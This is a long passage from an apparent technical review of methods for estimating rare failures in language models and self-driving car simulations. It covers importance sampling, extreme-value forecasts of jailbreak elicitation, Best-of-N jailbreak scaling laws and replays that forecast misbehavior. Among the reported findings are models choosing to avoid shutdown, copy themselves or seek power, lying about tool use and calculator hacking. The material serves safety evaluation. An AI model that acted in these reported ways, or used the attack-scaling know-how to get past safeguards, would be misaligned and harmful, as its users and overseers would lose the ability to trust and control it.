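| 1.2 × 10^-7 | 9.4 × 10^-8 | 0 |
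| 1.4 × 10^-8 | 1.3 × 10^-8 | 0 |

The comparison puts the chains at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues used one schedule of biases for all events and didn't tune it. For the most common token, the chains produced the event in 0.10% of texts, compared with 0.06% for the unbiased model, so the bias had hardly any effect. With a stronger bias, the chains might have produced the rarer tokens. The zeros are therefore better evidence about this schedule than about the method, although an evaluator without reference values would not know which schedule to use.

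### Copying promising drafts

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, weighted ensemble sampling, never changes the model's probabilities at all. It resembles multilevel splitting, but it keeps some of the unpromising cases as well. It works on a fixed number of half-written replies, each with a weight:

1. The original model extends every reply by a few tokens.
2. The algorithm groups the replies by some signal of where they are heading.
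3. It gives each group about the same number of replies, by copying replies in small groups and dropping some in large ones. It then shares out each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. After the last step, the estimate is the total weight of the replies that count as failures.

For example, if ten of 1,000 replies look suspicious, the algorithm may turn them into 100 and spread their combined weight of 1% over those 100. Because the weights always add up correctly, the estimate is unbiased whatever signal the algorithm uses, but a poor signal can make the estimate useless. When Liu and colleagues grouped the drafts at random on the toxic-story prompt, which has a true rate of about one in 80,000, 91% of runs returned zero.

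The best signal combined the model's internal activations early in the story with a toxicity score later. With it, the method needed about half as many samples as naive sampling, a much smaller saving than Yang and colleagues report for rarer events with a custom-built surrogate. The method assumes that a failure gives an early sign. A reply that turns harmful without warning in its last sentence is grouped with many harmless drafts for most of its length, and the algorithm drops drafts from that group.

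The same experiment shows that effective sample size can mislead. Random grouping had by far the highest value, 4,085, compared with about 750 for the signals that worked. The 4,085 must include harmless stories, because only 0.1% of the samples were toxic. The weights were even because the algorithm had learned nothing about where the failures were.

Sampling from the original model does have an advantage when the definition of failure changes. After the researchers widened their definition of toxicity, the unsafe-copy method's estimate was 58% too low. Weighted ensemble sampling also reused its old samples in that test, but with signals from the model's activations, its average estimates were within about 2% of the reference value. The newly added failures corresponded to part B for the old proposal.

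## Crash rates of simulated self-driving cars

The crash rate of a self-driving car depends on what other drivers do. Nobody knows the exact probabilities of their actions, whereas evaluators with a language model's weights know the exact target distribution of its replies. Evaluators of self-driving cars therefore fit a model of traffic to recorded driving, treat it as the target distribution, and estimate how often the car crashes in it. The estimate can be wrong because the search missed some kinds of crash or because the modeled traffic differs from real traffic.

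Measuring a low crash rate by driving real cars takes too long. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company whose car must crash less than once in 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without a crash.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested two simulated agents. One drives around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a humanoid body and fails if it falls over. Neither test includes traffic, so the evaluators could sample starting conditions from the true target distribution.

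After 300,000 training episodes, the final humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Another 300,000 episodes would produce about three falls, far too few to train a network to recognize dangerous starting positions. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, so the researchers trained a failure predictor on records from the agent's training. The predictor estimates the probability of failure, f(x), from a starting condition and a description of the agent, such as its stage of training.

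To find a failure, the algorithm draws a batch of starting conditions, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. To estimate the failure rate, it draws conditions from the target distribution and keeps each with probability √f(x), so the proposal is

Q(x) ∝ P(x) · √f(x)

The chance of keeping a condition x is proportional to √f(x), where f(x) is its predicted risk, so a condition with 100 times the predicted risk of another is ten times as likely to be kept. The square root comes from minimizing the variance, which depends on Σ P(x)² · r(x)/Q(x), where P is the target distribution, Q is the search distribution, and r(x) is the true chance of failure from x. This sum is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √r(x). P(x) cancels out of the importance weight P(x)/Q(x), which equals the average of √f over the target divided by √f(x). The evaluator therefore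 only needs to be able to draw from the target with little computation, and doesn't need to know any input's probability.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, naive sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, naive sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

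The first two rows are medians over five agents, and the last two give the number of episodes at which 95% of estimates fall within a factor of three of the true rate. The reduction in episodes is much smaller for estimation because a search can keep returning to the worst conditions, while an estimate has to cover all of them. Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against 5 million naive episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, which is good evidence that the predictor did not miss a large share of the failures.

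The method assumes that weak agents fail "in related ways" to the final one. Only the relative risks matter, since multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the proposal unchanged. But suppose training removes most failures on sharp bends and leaves a rare one on straight track. If the predictor still assigns a risk of 0.25 to bends and 0.0001 to straights, the method will keep half of the bends and 1% of the straights. With a limited budget, the estimate will then usually be too low.

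The starting positions that cause failures change during training. For one of the five humanoid agents, the researchers reran every starting position that had caused a fall in training. None caused another fall, although the agent still fell from other positions. The predictor found a failure within 56 episodes for every humanoid agent, so it had learned more than which past positions caused failures. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running naive sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes, but it only protects against missing failures that are common enough for naive sampling to find.

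### Cross-entropy search over traffic

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) added traffic by putting the tested car among five others on a simulated two-kilometer stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They measured how often the time to collision fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds.

For their traffic model, the researchers chose the distributions of the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds themselves. To model the other drivers' behavior, they trained several neural networks to imitate drivers in highway videos, then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer. Each draw from that distribution gives a slightly different style of driving.

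The cross-entropy method then looks for a proposal that produces more danger:

1. Draw 5,000 scenarios from the current proposal, starting with the traffic model itself.
2. Run them and pick out the 1% with the shortest times to collision.
3. Weight these by their importance weights and move the proposal's parameters toward their average.
4. Repeat for 100 rounds and keep the proposal whose worst 1% was the most dangerous.
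5. Draw 100,000 new scenarios from it and reweight them to estimate the probability.

Under the resulting proposal distribution, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. This distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as naive sampling. The gain is modest partly because the researchers let the average of each driving weight move by no more than 0.01, to keep the drivers realistic and the calculations stable.

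O'Kelly and colleagues checked their cross-entropy estimates for one car, which steers mainly by laser sensors, against 1.3 million naive simulations. For the rarest event, the naive rate was 12 in a million, with a standard error of 3, and the cross-entropy estimate was 20 in a million, with a standard error of 9. At a less strict threshold, the cross-entropy estimate was 19% below the naive rate, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

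For a second car, which uses a camera, the cross-entropy estimates were 33% to 56% lower than the naive ones at all four thresholds. The thresholds share the same simulations, so a single chance error could explain all four gaps. A proposal distribution that undersampled some kinds of dangerous situations would produce the same pattern, and the researchers did not do a long naive run for this car that could distinguish the two explanations.

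### Dominating points

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, explain what a proposal must include to avoid this error. Suppose that scenarios follow a normal distribution with mean m and covariance Σ. A set of failures is a dominating set if, for every failure x, it contains a point a with

(a − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0

and if removing any point would break this condition. Geometrically, each dominating point a has a plane through it, and a is the most likely failure on the far side of that plane. A car might have one such point for a neighbor swerving in from the left and another for a neighbor swerving in from the right. Arief and colleagues prove that a mixture of normal distributions, one centered on each dominating point, estimates the failure probability efficiently.

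Missing one of the points causes the same hidden under-coverage as in language-model outputs. Suppose that a neighboring car's sideways drift follows a standard normal distribution, and that a crash occurs if it drifts more than 5 standard deviations to the left or 4.5 to the right. These have probabilities of 2.9 × 10^-7 and 3.4 × 10^-6, for a total crash rate of 3.7 × 10^-6. An evaluator who knows only about the left side centers the proposal at 5 standard deviations to the left, so each draw has about one chance in 10^21 of producing a crash on the right. After 10,000 draws, the estimate will be close to 2.9 × 10^-7, with a standard error of about 2.4%, although the true rate is about 13 times as high.

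The researchers found the same error in a two-dimensional test with two dominating points. The cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal found only one of the points and gave about half the true probability, usually with a reported relative error below 5%. It performed well with a mixture of two normal distributions. Multilevel splitting underestimated the probability by 30% to 40%. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), industry engineers already use similar splitting methods but name scenarios with many dimensions as a key limitation.

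A larger mixture doesn't always solve the problem. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) includes a test in which the failure region is everything outside a five-dimensional ball, so every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point. Cross-entropy proposals with 25, 50 and 75 components all underestimated the failure probability, even though their estimated errors were small.

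### An upper bound from monotonicity

Arief and colleagues replace the direct estimate with an upper bound. They assume that the failure region is monotone, meaning that if a scenario causes a crash, so does every scenario that is at least as extreme in every respect. A test without a crash then rules out crashes in all milder scenarios. For example, if a car stays safe when the driver ahead brakes at 4 and then at 6 meters per second squared, it must also be safe at 3 and then 5.

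Each safe test therefore shows that a box of milder scenarios is also safe. The method treats everything outside the boxes as a failure, including untested scenarios. This enlarged region contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the true rate. The evaluator also knows the region's exact shape and can find all its dominating points, which is impossible for the real failure region.

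The boxes leave a jagged boundary with many unnecessary dominating points. Arief and colleagues smooth it by training a neural network to separate safe tests from crashes, then making the network stricter until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes. An optimization program then finds the smoother region's dominating points one by one. In their driving test, this reduced the number of points from 5,644 to 42. A poor network makes the bound looser, but it remains valid apart from sampling error.

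In that test, a car follows another for 60 seconds while the leader changes its throttle at random every four seconds, giving 15 random inputs. The follower uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets acceleration from speed and distance. Naive sampling found no crashes in 10,000 runs. The researchers say that about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds, are enough to estimate the bound to within about 1%, compared with 3.7 months for naive sampling. The bound itself could still be far above the true crash rate, since the 1% measures only how precisely the bound is estimated.

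Monotonicity is plausible here because a smooth formula controls the follower, and harder braking by the leader leaves the follower less room. To check it, the researchers plotted crashes for each pair of the first five inputs, holding the rest constant, and every plot looked monotone. These plots cover only ten of the 105 possible pairs.

The assumption that any scenario milder than a safe test is also safe is less plausible for a real car in mixed traffic. A pedestrian who steps out much earlier or much later than the car arrives is safe, but one who steps out in between may be hit. Commercial planners also have emergency overrides. If hard braking ahead triggers the override and moderate braking doesn't, the car might avoid a crash in the first case and crash in the second. The evaluator would then count a box of milder scenarios as safe even though it contains a crash, and the "upper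 bound" could be too low. Finding a crash in a scenario milder than a safe test disproves the assumption, but finding none doesn't prove it.

For tasks that are not monotone, Arief and colleagues suggest training a mapping to a space where the tasks become monotone, but they have not built one. Text would need such a mapping because prompts have no natural order from mild to extreme. Ordering prompts by how openly they ask for something harmful would fail, since models often refuse a blunt request but answer a series of milder ones.

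### Errors in the fitted traffic model

Even a perfect estimator gives only the crash rate in the modeled traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the crash probability is meaningful only if the traffic model can be estimated from data, and that highway videos do not show how people drive around self-driving cars. They add that the search can still find dangerous scenarios even when the model is wrong.

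In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, then measured how far real vehicles departed from the prediction. Departures of more than five predicted standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as they would be under a normal distribution.

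That factor probably overstates how much the shape of the distribution matters. Under a normal distribution, departures of five or more standard deviations from the mean have a probability of 5.7 × 10^-7, so 71,000 times as many would be about 4% of all observations. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values five or more of its own standard deviations from the mean. The network's predicted standard deviations must therefore have been too small in at least some datasets, and a wider normal distribution would have removed part of the error.

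With normally distributed departures, Chen and colleagues' simulator produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles of human driving. The real rate is about two crashes per million miles, which implies about 70 over that distance. By the 3/n rule, the simulator's crash rate was at least 23 times too low. Importance sampling in this simulator would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

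The researchers replaced the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one, in which the probability of a departure larger than s is

(1 + s/a)^(1/k), with a > 0 and k < 0

The simulated rate rose to 3.1 crashes per million miles, which does not differ significantly from the real rate. But the reported test statistic implies only about four simulated crashes, so the simulator's true rate could be roughly one to eight per million miles.

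Other evaluators adjust the traffic model until its crashes match official records. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, give each simulated driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking a nearby vehicle. They adjust the chances of different errors and rerun the simulation until the mix of crash types is close to the real one. A 2025 version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. This method corrects how often simulated human drivers crash, but a self-driving car may be vulnerable to behavior that human drivers handle easily and that never appears in crash records.

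The search in this framework has a similar weakness. At each moment, it multiplies the probability of each maneuver a nearby car could make by the chance that the maneuver would cause a crash. It then makes the dangerous maneuvers of the most threatening car more frequent. To calculate the chance of a crash, it uses a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. This assumes that the two have trouble in similar situations. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. If the human model would have no chance of crashing in such a situation, the search does not make the situation more frequent, and the test finds those crashes no faster than naive sampling.

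Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck's planner by adding random errors to where it perceived a car cutting in ahead. Instead of fitting a distribution, they treat the assumed errors as an upper limit that real sensors must stay within. They reason that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe, which is again a monotonicity assumption.

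Naive sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts an upper limit of 0.15% on the crash rate under the assumed errors. One search method caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but nearly all followed a single pattern. Another caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but they were more varied and more likely to occur. The researchers did not reweight the results, so neither percentage is a crash rate. Four of the second method's nine collisions were physically unavoidable by the time the truck had to brake, so the number of planner failures also depends on whether the judge counts those four.

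## Forecasting the worst query from a small test set

Unlike importance sampling and multilevel splitting, which estimate a failure rate by producing failures, extreme-value forecasting can start from a test in which nothing failed. The evaluator measures how close each test query came to causing a failure, works out how the highest values grow with the number of queries, and extends that trend to the number of queries expected in deployment.

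Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measure closeness by each query's elicitation probability, r. If the highest r among 1,000 test queries is one in 10,000, sampling one reply per query will very probably reveal nothing unsafe. But 100,000 queries from the same source will include riskier ones, and the method forecasts the highest r among them.

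### Why the tail might be straight

The method first turns each elicitation probability into a score:

s = −ln(−ln r)

A probability of 10^-6 has a score of −2.63, 10^-4 has −2.22, 0.5 has 0.37 and 0.9 has 2.25. Scores can take any value, so extending a line through them never gives a probability above 1.

Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many independent draws. If the largest draw, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one of three families, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel distribution. Let S(s) be the share of queries that score above s. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

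S(s) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(s − μ)/β)) ≈ exp(−(s − μ)/β) for large s

Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

ln S(s) ≈ a·s + b, where a = −1/β and b = μ/β

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.

The choice of Gumbel is based partly on an analogy with language model training, in which the logarithm of a model's error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Jones and colleagues suggest that trying more queries resembles using more computing power in training. Even if the analogy holds, the theory does not guarantee a straight tail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the log survival of a normal distribution keeps curving, although its largest values approach a Gumbel distribution. A line can therefore fit a short stretch of the tail well and still be inaccurate further out.

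### From the line to a forecast

Let s_n be the score that one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest score among n queries. By definition S(s_n) = 1/n, so

−ln n = a·s_n + b

s_n = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting the score back into a probability r_n gives

−ln r_n = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −ln r_n shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose that the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^-6 and the top 0.1% at least 10^-4. Then −ln r falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, and the forecast keeps dividing by 1.5:

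| Number of queries | −ln r for the worst query | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.8 | 45% |

Jones and colleagues print the formula with ln n − b, but the algebra gives ln n + b. In the example, where a is −5.68 and b is −19.5, the correct formula gives the 0.01% used to fit the line for 1,000 queries, while the printed one gives 99%. The error is probably only in the text, since forecasts made with the printed formula would have been useless. Schwarzer and Niekum give the correct sign.

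The same line gives two other forecasts. The first is what Jones and colleagues call the behavior frequency, the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold. Putting the threshold's score into the line gives this share, which in the example is about one query in 2.4 billion for a threshold of 0.5. The second is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries elicits the behavior when each gets a single reply. In the example, this is about 12% for 100,000 queries.

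### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers repeatedly split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test set and used it to forecast the score of the worst query in the deployment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

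They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, so typical queries largely determine its estimate of the tail. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a separate test on misaligned actions.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal |
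|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that cause a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

For the worst query, an error of 1.7 is about a factor of 50. Most forecasts were closer than that, with 72% within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut the line's average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 but barely changed the log-normal error. The line also gave too low a value, which is the dangerous direction, in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

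To test misaligned actions, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Errors for the worst system prompt were small partly because many prompts already made the misaligned answer likely. On questions where no test prompt raised the probability of that answer above 0.5, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. The two methods performed about equally well when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions. The researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not match behavior on open-ended tasks.

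Most of the chemical and biological forecasts concern the probability of one fixed sentence that answers the question, which can be calculated in a single run of the model. But a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained a key term. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for simply reporting the highest value in the test set. When the worst deployment query had a probability above 0.5 and no test query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time, not counting false alarms. Sampling at this scale takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates of elicitation probability, which take less, could replace the fixed sentences.

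### What ten scores can establish

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adjust their queries based on the model's replies. They suggest building test sets from past usage, which works only if real traffic doesn't drift. The method also assumes that the test has reached the part of the tail where the line is straight.

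The ten highest of 1,000 scores span one tenfold range of rarity, from one query in 100 to one in 1,000. A forecast for 90,000 queries extends the fitted line over about two more tenfold ranges, and a forecast for a billion extends it over six. Jones and colleagues think the method could extrapolate to billions of queries, but they tested it only up to 90,000 queries for the worst query and 500,000 for the aggregate risk.

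Even if the tail is exactly straight, ten scores determine its slope only to within about 30%. In the example above, an error of that size in how fast the score grows would change the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to 0.5% or 4%. Schwarzer and Niekum show that with ten scores this noise makes forecasts too high on average, which may explain why only 34% of the forecasts for the worst query were too low. Curvature adds an error that depends on the model. It makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than the line and too high if it is lighter.

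Jones and colleagues propose checking which of the three families fits the scores, but this takes far more data than they used. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated a shape parameter for the toxicity scores of models' replies. The parameter is zero for a straight tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the parameter by 0.28, and the top 5% of scores, 100 in each condition, passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a real difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 tail scores per condition, so ten scores provide almost no information about curvature.

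Zhou's results also give the Gumbel assumption some support. After a transformation that stretches probabilities over the whole number line, as the double logarithm does, two of the four models had tails consistent with a shape parameter of zero. The other two had slightly lighter tails, which would make a straight-line forecast too high. But these scores measure the toxicity of single replies, and elicitation probabilities may behave differently.

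### A rare group of queries outside the test

Now add one group of queries to the earlier example. One query in 20,000 belongs to the group and has an elicitation probability of 0.9, perhaps because it uses a language or file format that safety training neglected. The chance that 1,000 test queries include none of them is

(1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 ≈ 95%

In those tests, the ten highest scores, the fitted line and the forecast are the same as if the group did not exist. But a deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about five queries from that group.

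| Quantity for 100,000 queries | Forecast | With the rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst elicitation probability | 1.7% | 90% |
| Chance of at least one failure | 12% | 99% |
| Share of queries above 0.5 | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

The forecast is about 54 times too low for the worst query and about 120,000 times too low for the number of queries that exceed 0.5. The test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so the first assumption holds, and the test scores can lie on a perfectly straight line. The test would need about 60,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the group, and a test that large would nearly replicate the deployment.

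Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about one-sixtieth of the result for 2,050 others. They had split the prompts at random and extrapolated to only about eight times as many. A rare group of prompts or a heavy tail could produce this pattern.

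One proposal is to change the model so that the forecast is more accurate. The method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment during fine-tuning, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. It allows only adjustments that would lower an input's risk, so that the model doesn't become predictable by becoming riskier. In two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a grid with rare traps, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 60 and 14. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a median factor of 3.3. The training can straighten the tail only for kinds of input in its large set, so a group missing from that set would remain a problem.

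### Repeated attempts at the same requests

Another kind of forecast keeps a fixed list of harmful requests and increases the number of attempts at each. Let A(N) be the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that many models roughly follow a power law:

−ln A(N) ≈ c · N^(−b)

For example, if half of the requests succeed within 1,000 attempts and b is 0.3, the law predicts that 71% will succeed within 10,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to 1,000 attempts on text models and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that the attempts must be genuinely different, since sending the same prompt 1,000 times to a model that always gives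 the same reply amounts to one attempt.

The power law is surprising because no single request follows it. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that all N fail is (1 − r)^N, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the law by averaging over requests. Suppose that near zero the density of success probabilities across requests is about C · r^(b−1). For large N,

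1 − A(N) ≈ C ∫ e^(−N·r) · r^(b−1) dr = C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

Here Γ(b) is a constant, and 1 − A(N) is close to −ln A(N) once most requests have succeeded. Easy requests succeed early, and the hard ones that remain slow the rise in the average. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law appears only if the density has this shape near zero. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law because every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

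These laws therefore depend on the lowest success probabilities, whereas Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the highest. A good power-law fit helps predict how long a persistent attacker will need to succeed on the requests a model resists most, but not whether ordinary traffic contains an unseen query that readily makes the model fail.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit the distribution of success probabilities directly. They assume a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its parameter α from n attempts per request. The forecast is

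A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) · (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. Treating each request's observed success rate as exact gave an error of 12.04 points, because it implies that a request that failed all 100 attempts can never succeed. The best attack also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values describe one set of requests and that every extrapolation may change if the requests do.

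### When the power law breaks

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan derive a law with an additional exponential term:

1 − A(N) ≈ c · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

The constant μ is zero if some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of an unsafe reply, μ is positive and the remaining resistance eventually falls exponentially. This exponential pattern appeared when a strong attack was used on a relatively weak model, while a stronger model continued to follow a power law under attack.

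*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) attributes the exponential stage to the limited number of requests. An average over 400 requests is a sum of 400 exponentials, and after enough attempts only the hardest request still matters, so the curve must become exponential even if a larger collection would contain harder requests. When the curve was recalculated for random subsets, the exponential stage began later as the number of requests grew. A stronger attack would make the stage begin earlier whether or not the limited number of requests causes it, so comparing attacks on one fixed list cannot test this explanation.

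Biroli also finds no fixed power law before that stage. On one Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. Biroli fitted three laws to at most 100 attempts on two Qwen models and extended them to 10,000. Depending on the model and judge, the predicted share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20 for the power law, 1.3 to 2 for the Beta distribution and at most 1.2 for Biroli's own five-parameter law. These forecasts go a hundred times beyond the data, compared with ten times for Hughes and Feng, which may explain why the simpler laws did better in the earlier tests. Support for the five-parameter law so far comes only from Biroli's own tests on small open models.

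The choice of judge matters more than the choice of law. On the same replies, one automated judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. In a blind human check, 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. Biroli's law extrapolated about equally well with either judge, so an accurate forecast of flagged replies can still greatly overstate the harm.

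## Replaying past conversations to predict a new model's failures

Jones and colleagues suggested building test sets from past usage, but they checked their forecasts only against simulated deployments. OpenAI has built such test sets and compared the forecasts with real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take old ChatGPT conversations, have a new model write the next reply, and count how many replies contain misbehavior. The search distribution is the previous model's traffic, and the target distribution is the traffic the new model will receive. The researchers expect the two to be similar, so they use the measured rate as the forecast, without importance weights.

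### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message. This opening is the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
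4. Fix the instructions for an automated judge in each category of misbehavior, and record the share of replies that it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judges on the new model's real traffic and compare.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the replay can't show how users would respond to that reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

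Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern behavior such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 judged every reply.

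The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the replays more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, the day before it first looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made its own method look worse by comparison.

### How close the forecasts came

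The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
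| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

Across three releases and 20 categories, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the most common category is about 150 times as frequent as the rarest, so any forecast that gets the common and rare categories roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

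Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts would beat the previous model's rates, and the results did not support this (p = 0.66). They scored a forecast p against K flagged replies out of N with the loss

−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

and averaged the loss over the categories. Common categories dominate this average. The forecasts gained most on lying about tools, which had tripled since GPT-5.2, and lost about as much on fabricated facts. They did better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in 8 of 11 categories, and where it had changed less, in 3 of 9. An old rate is hard to beat when little has changed.

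The researchers also compared their method with Challenging Prompts, a test set OpenAI uses in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The set consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the categories. For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test set predicted no change at each release. Without extremism, the replays were correct in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10.

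Over all 27 changes, the replays were right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. This comparison is a fairer guide to how much the method helps in practice than one limited to large changes, because a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large.

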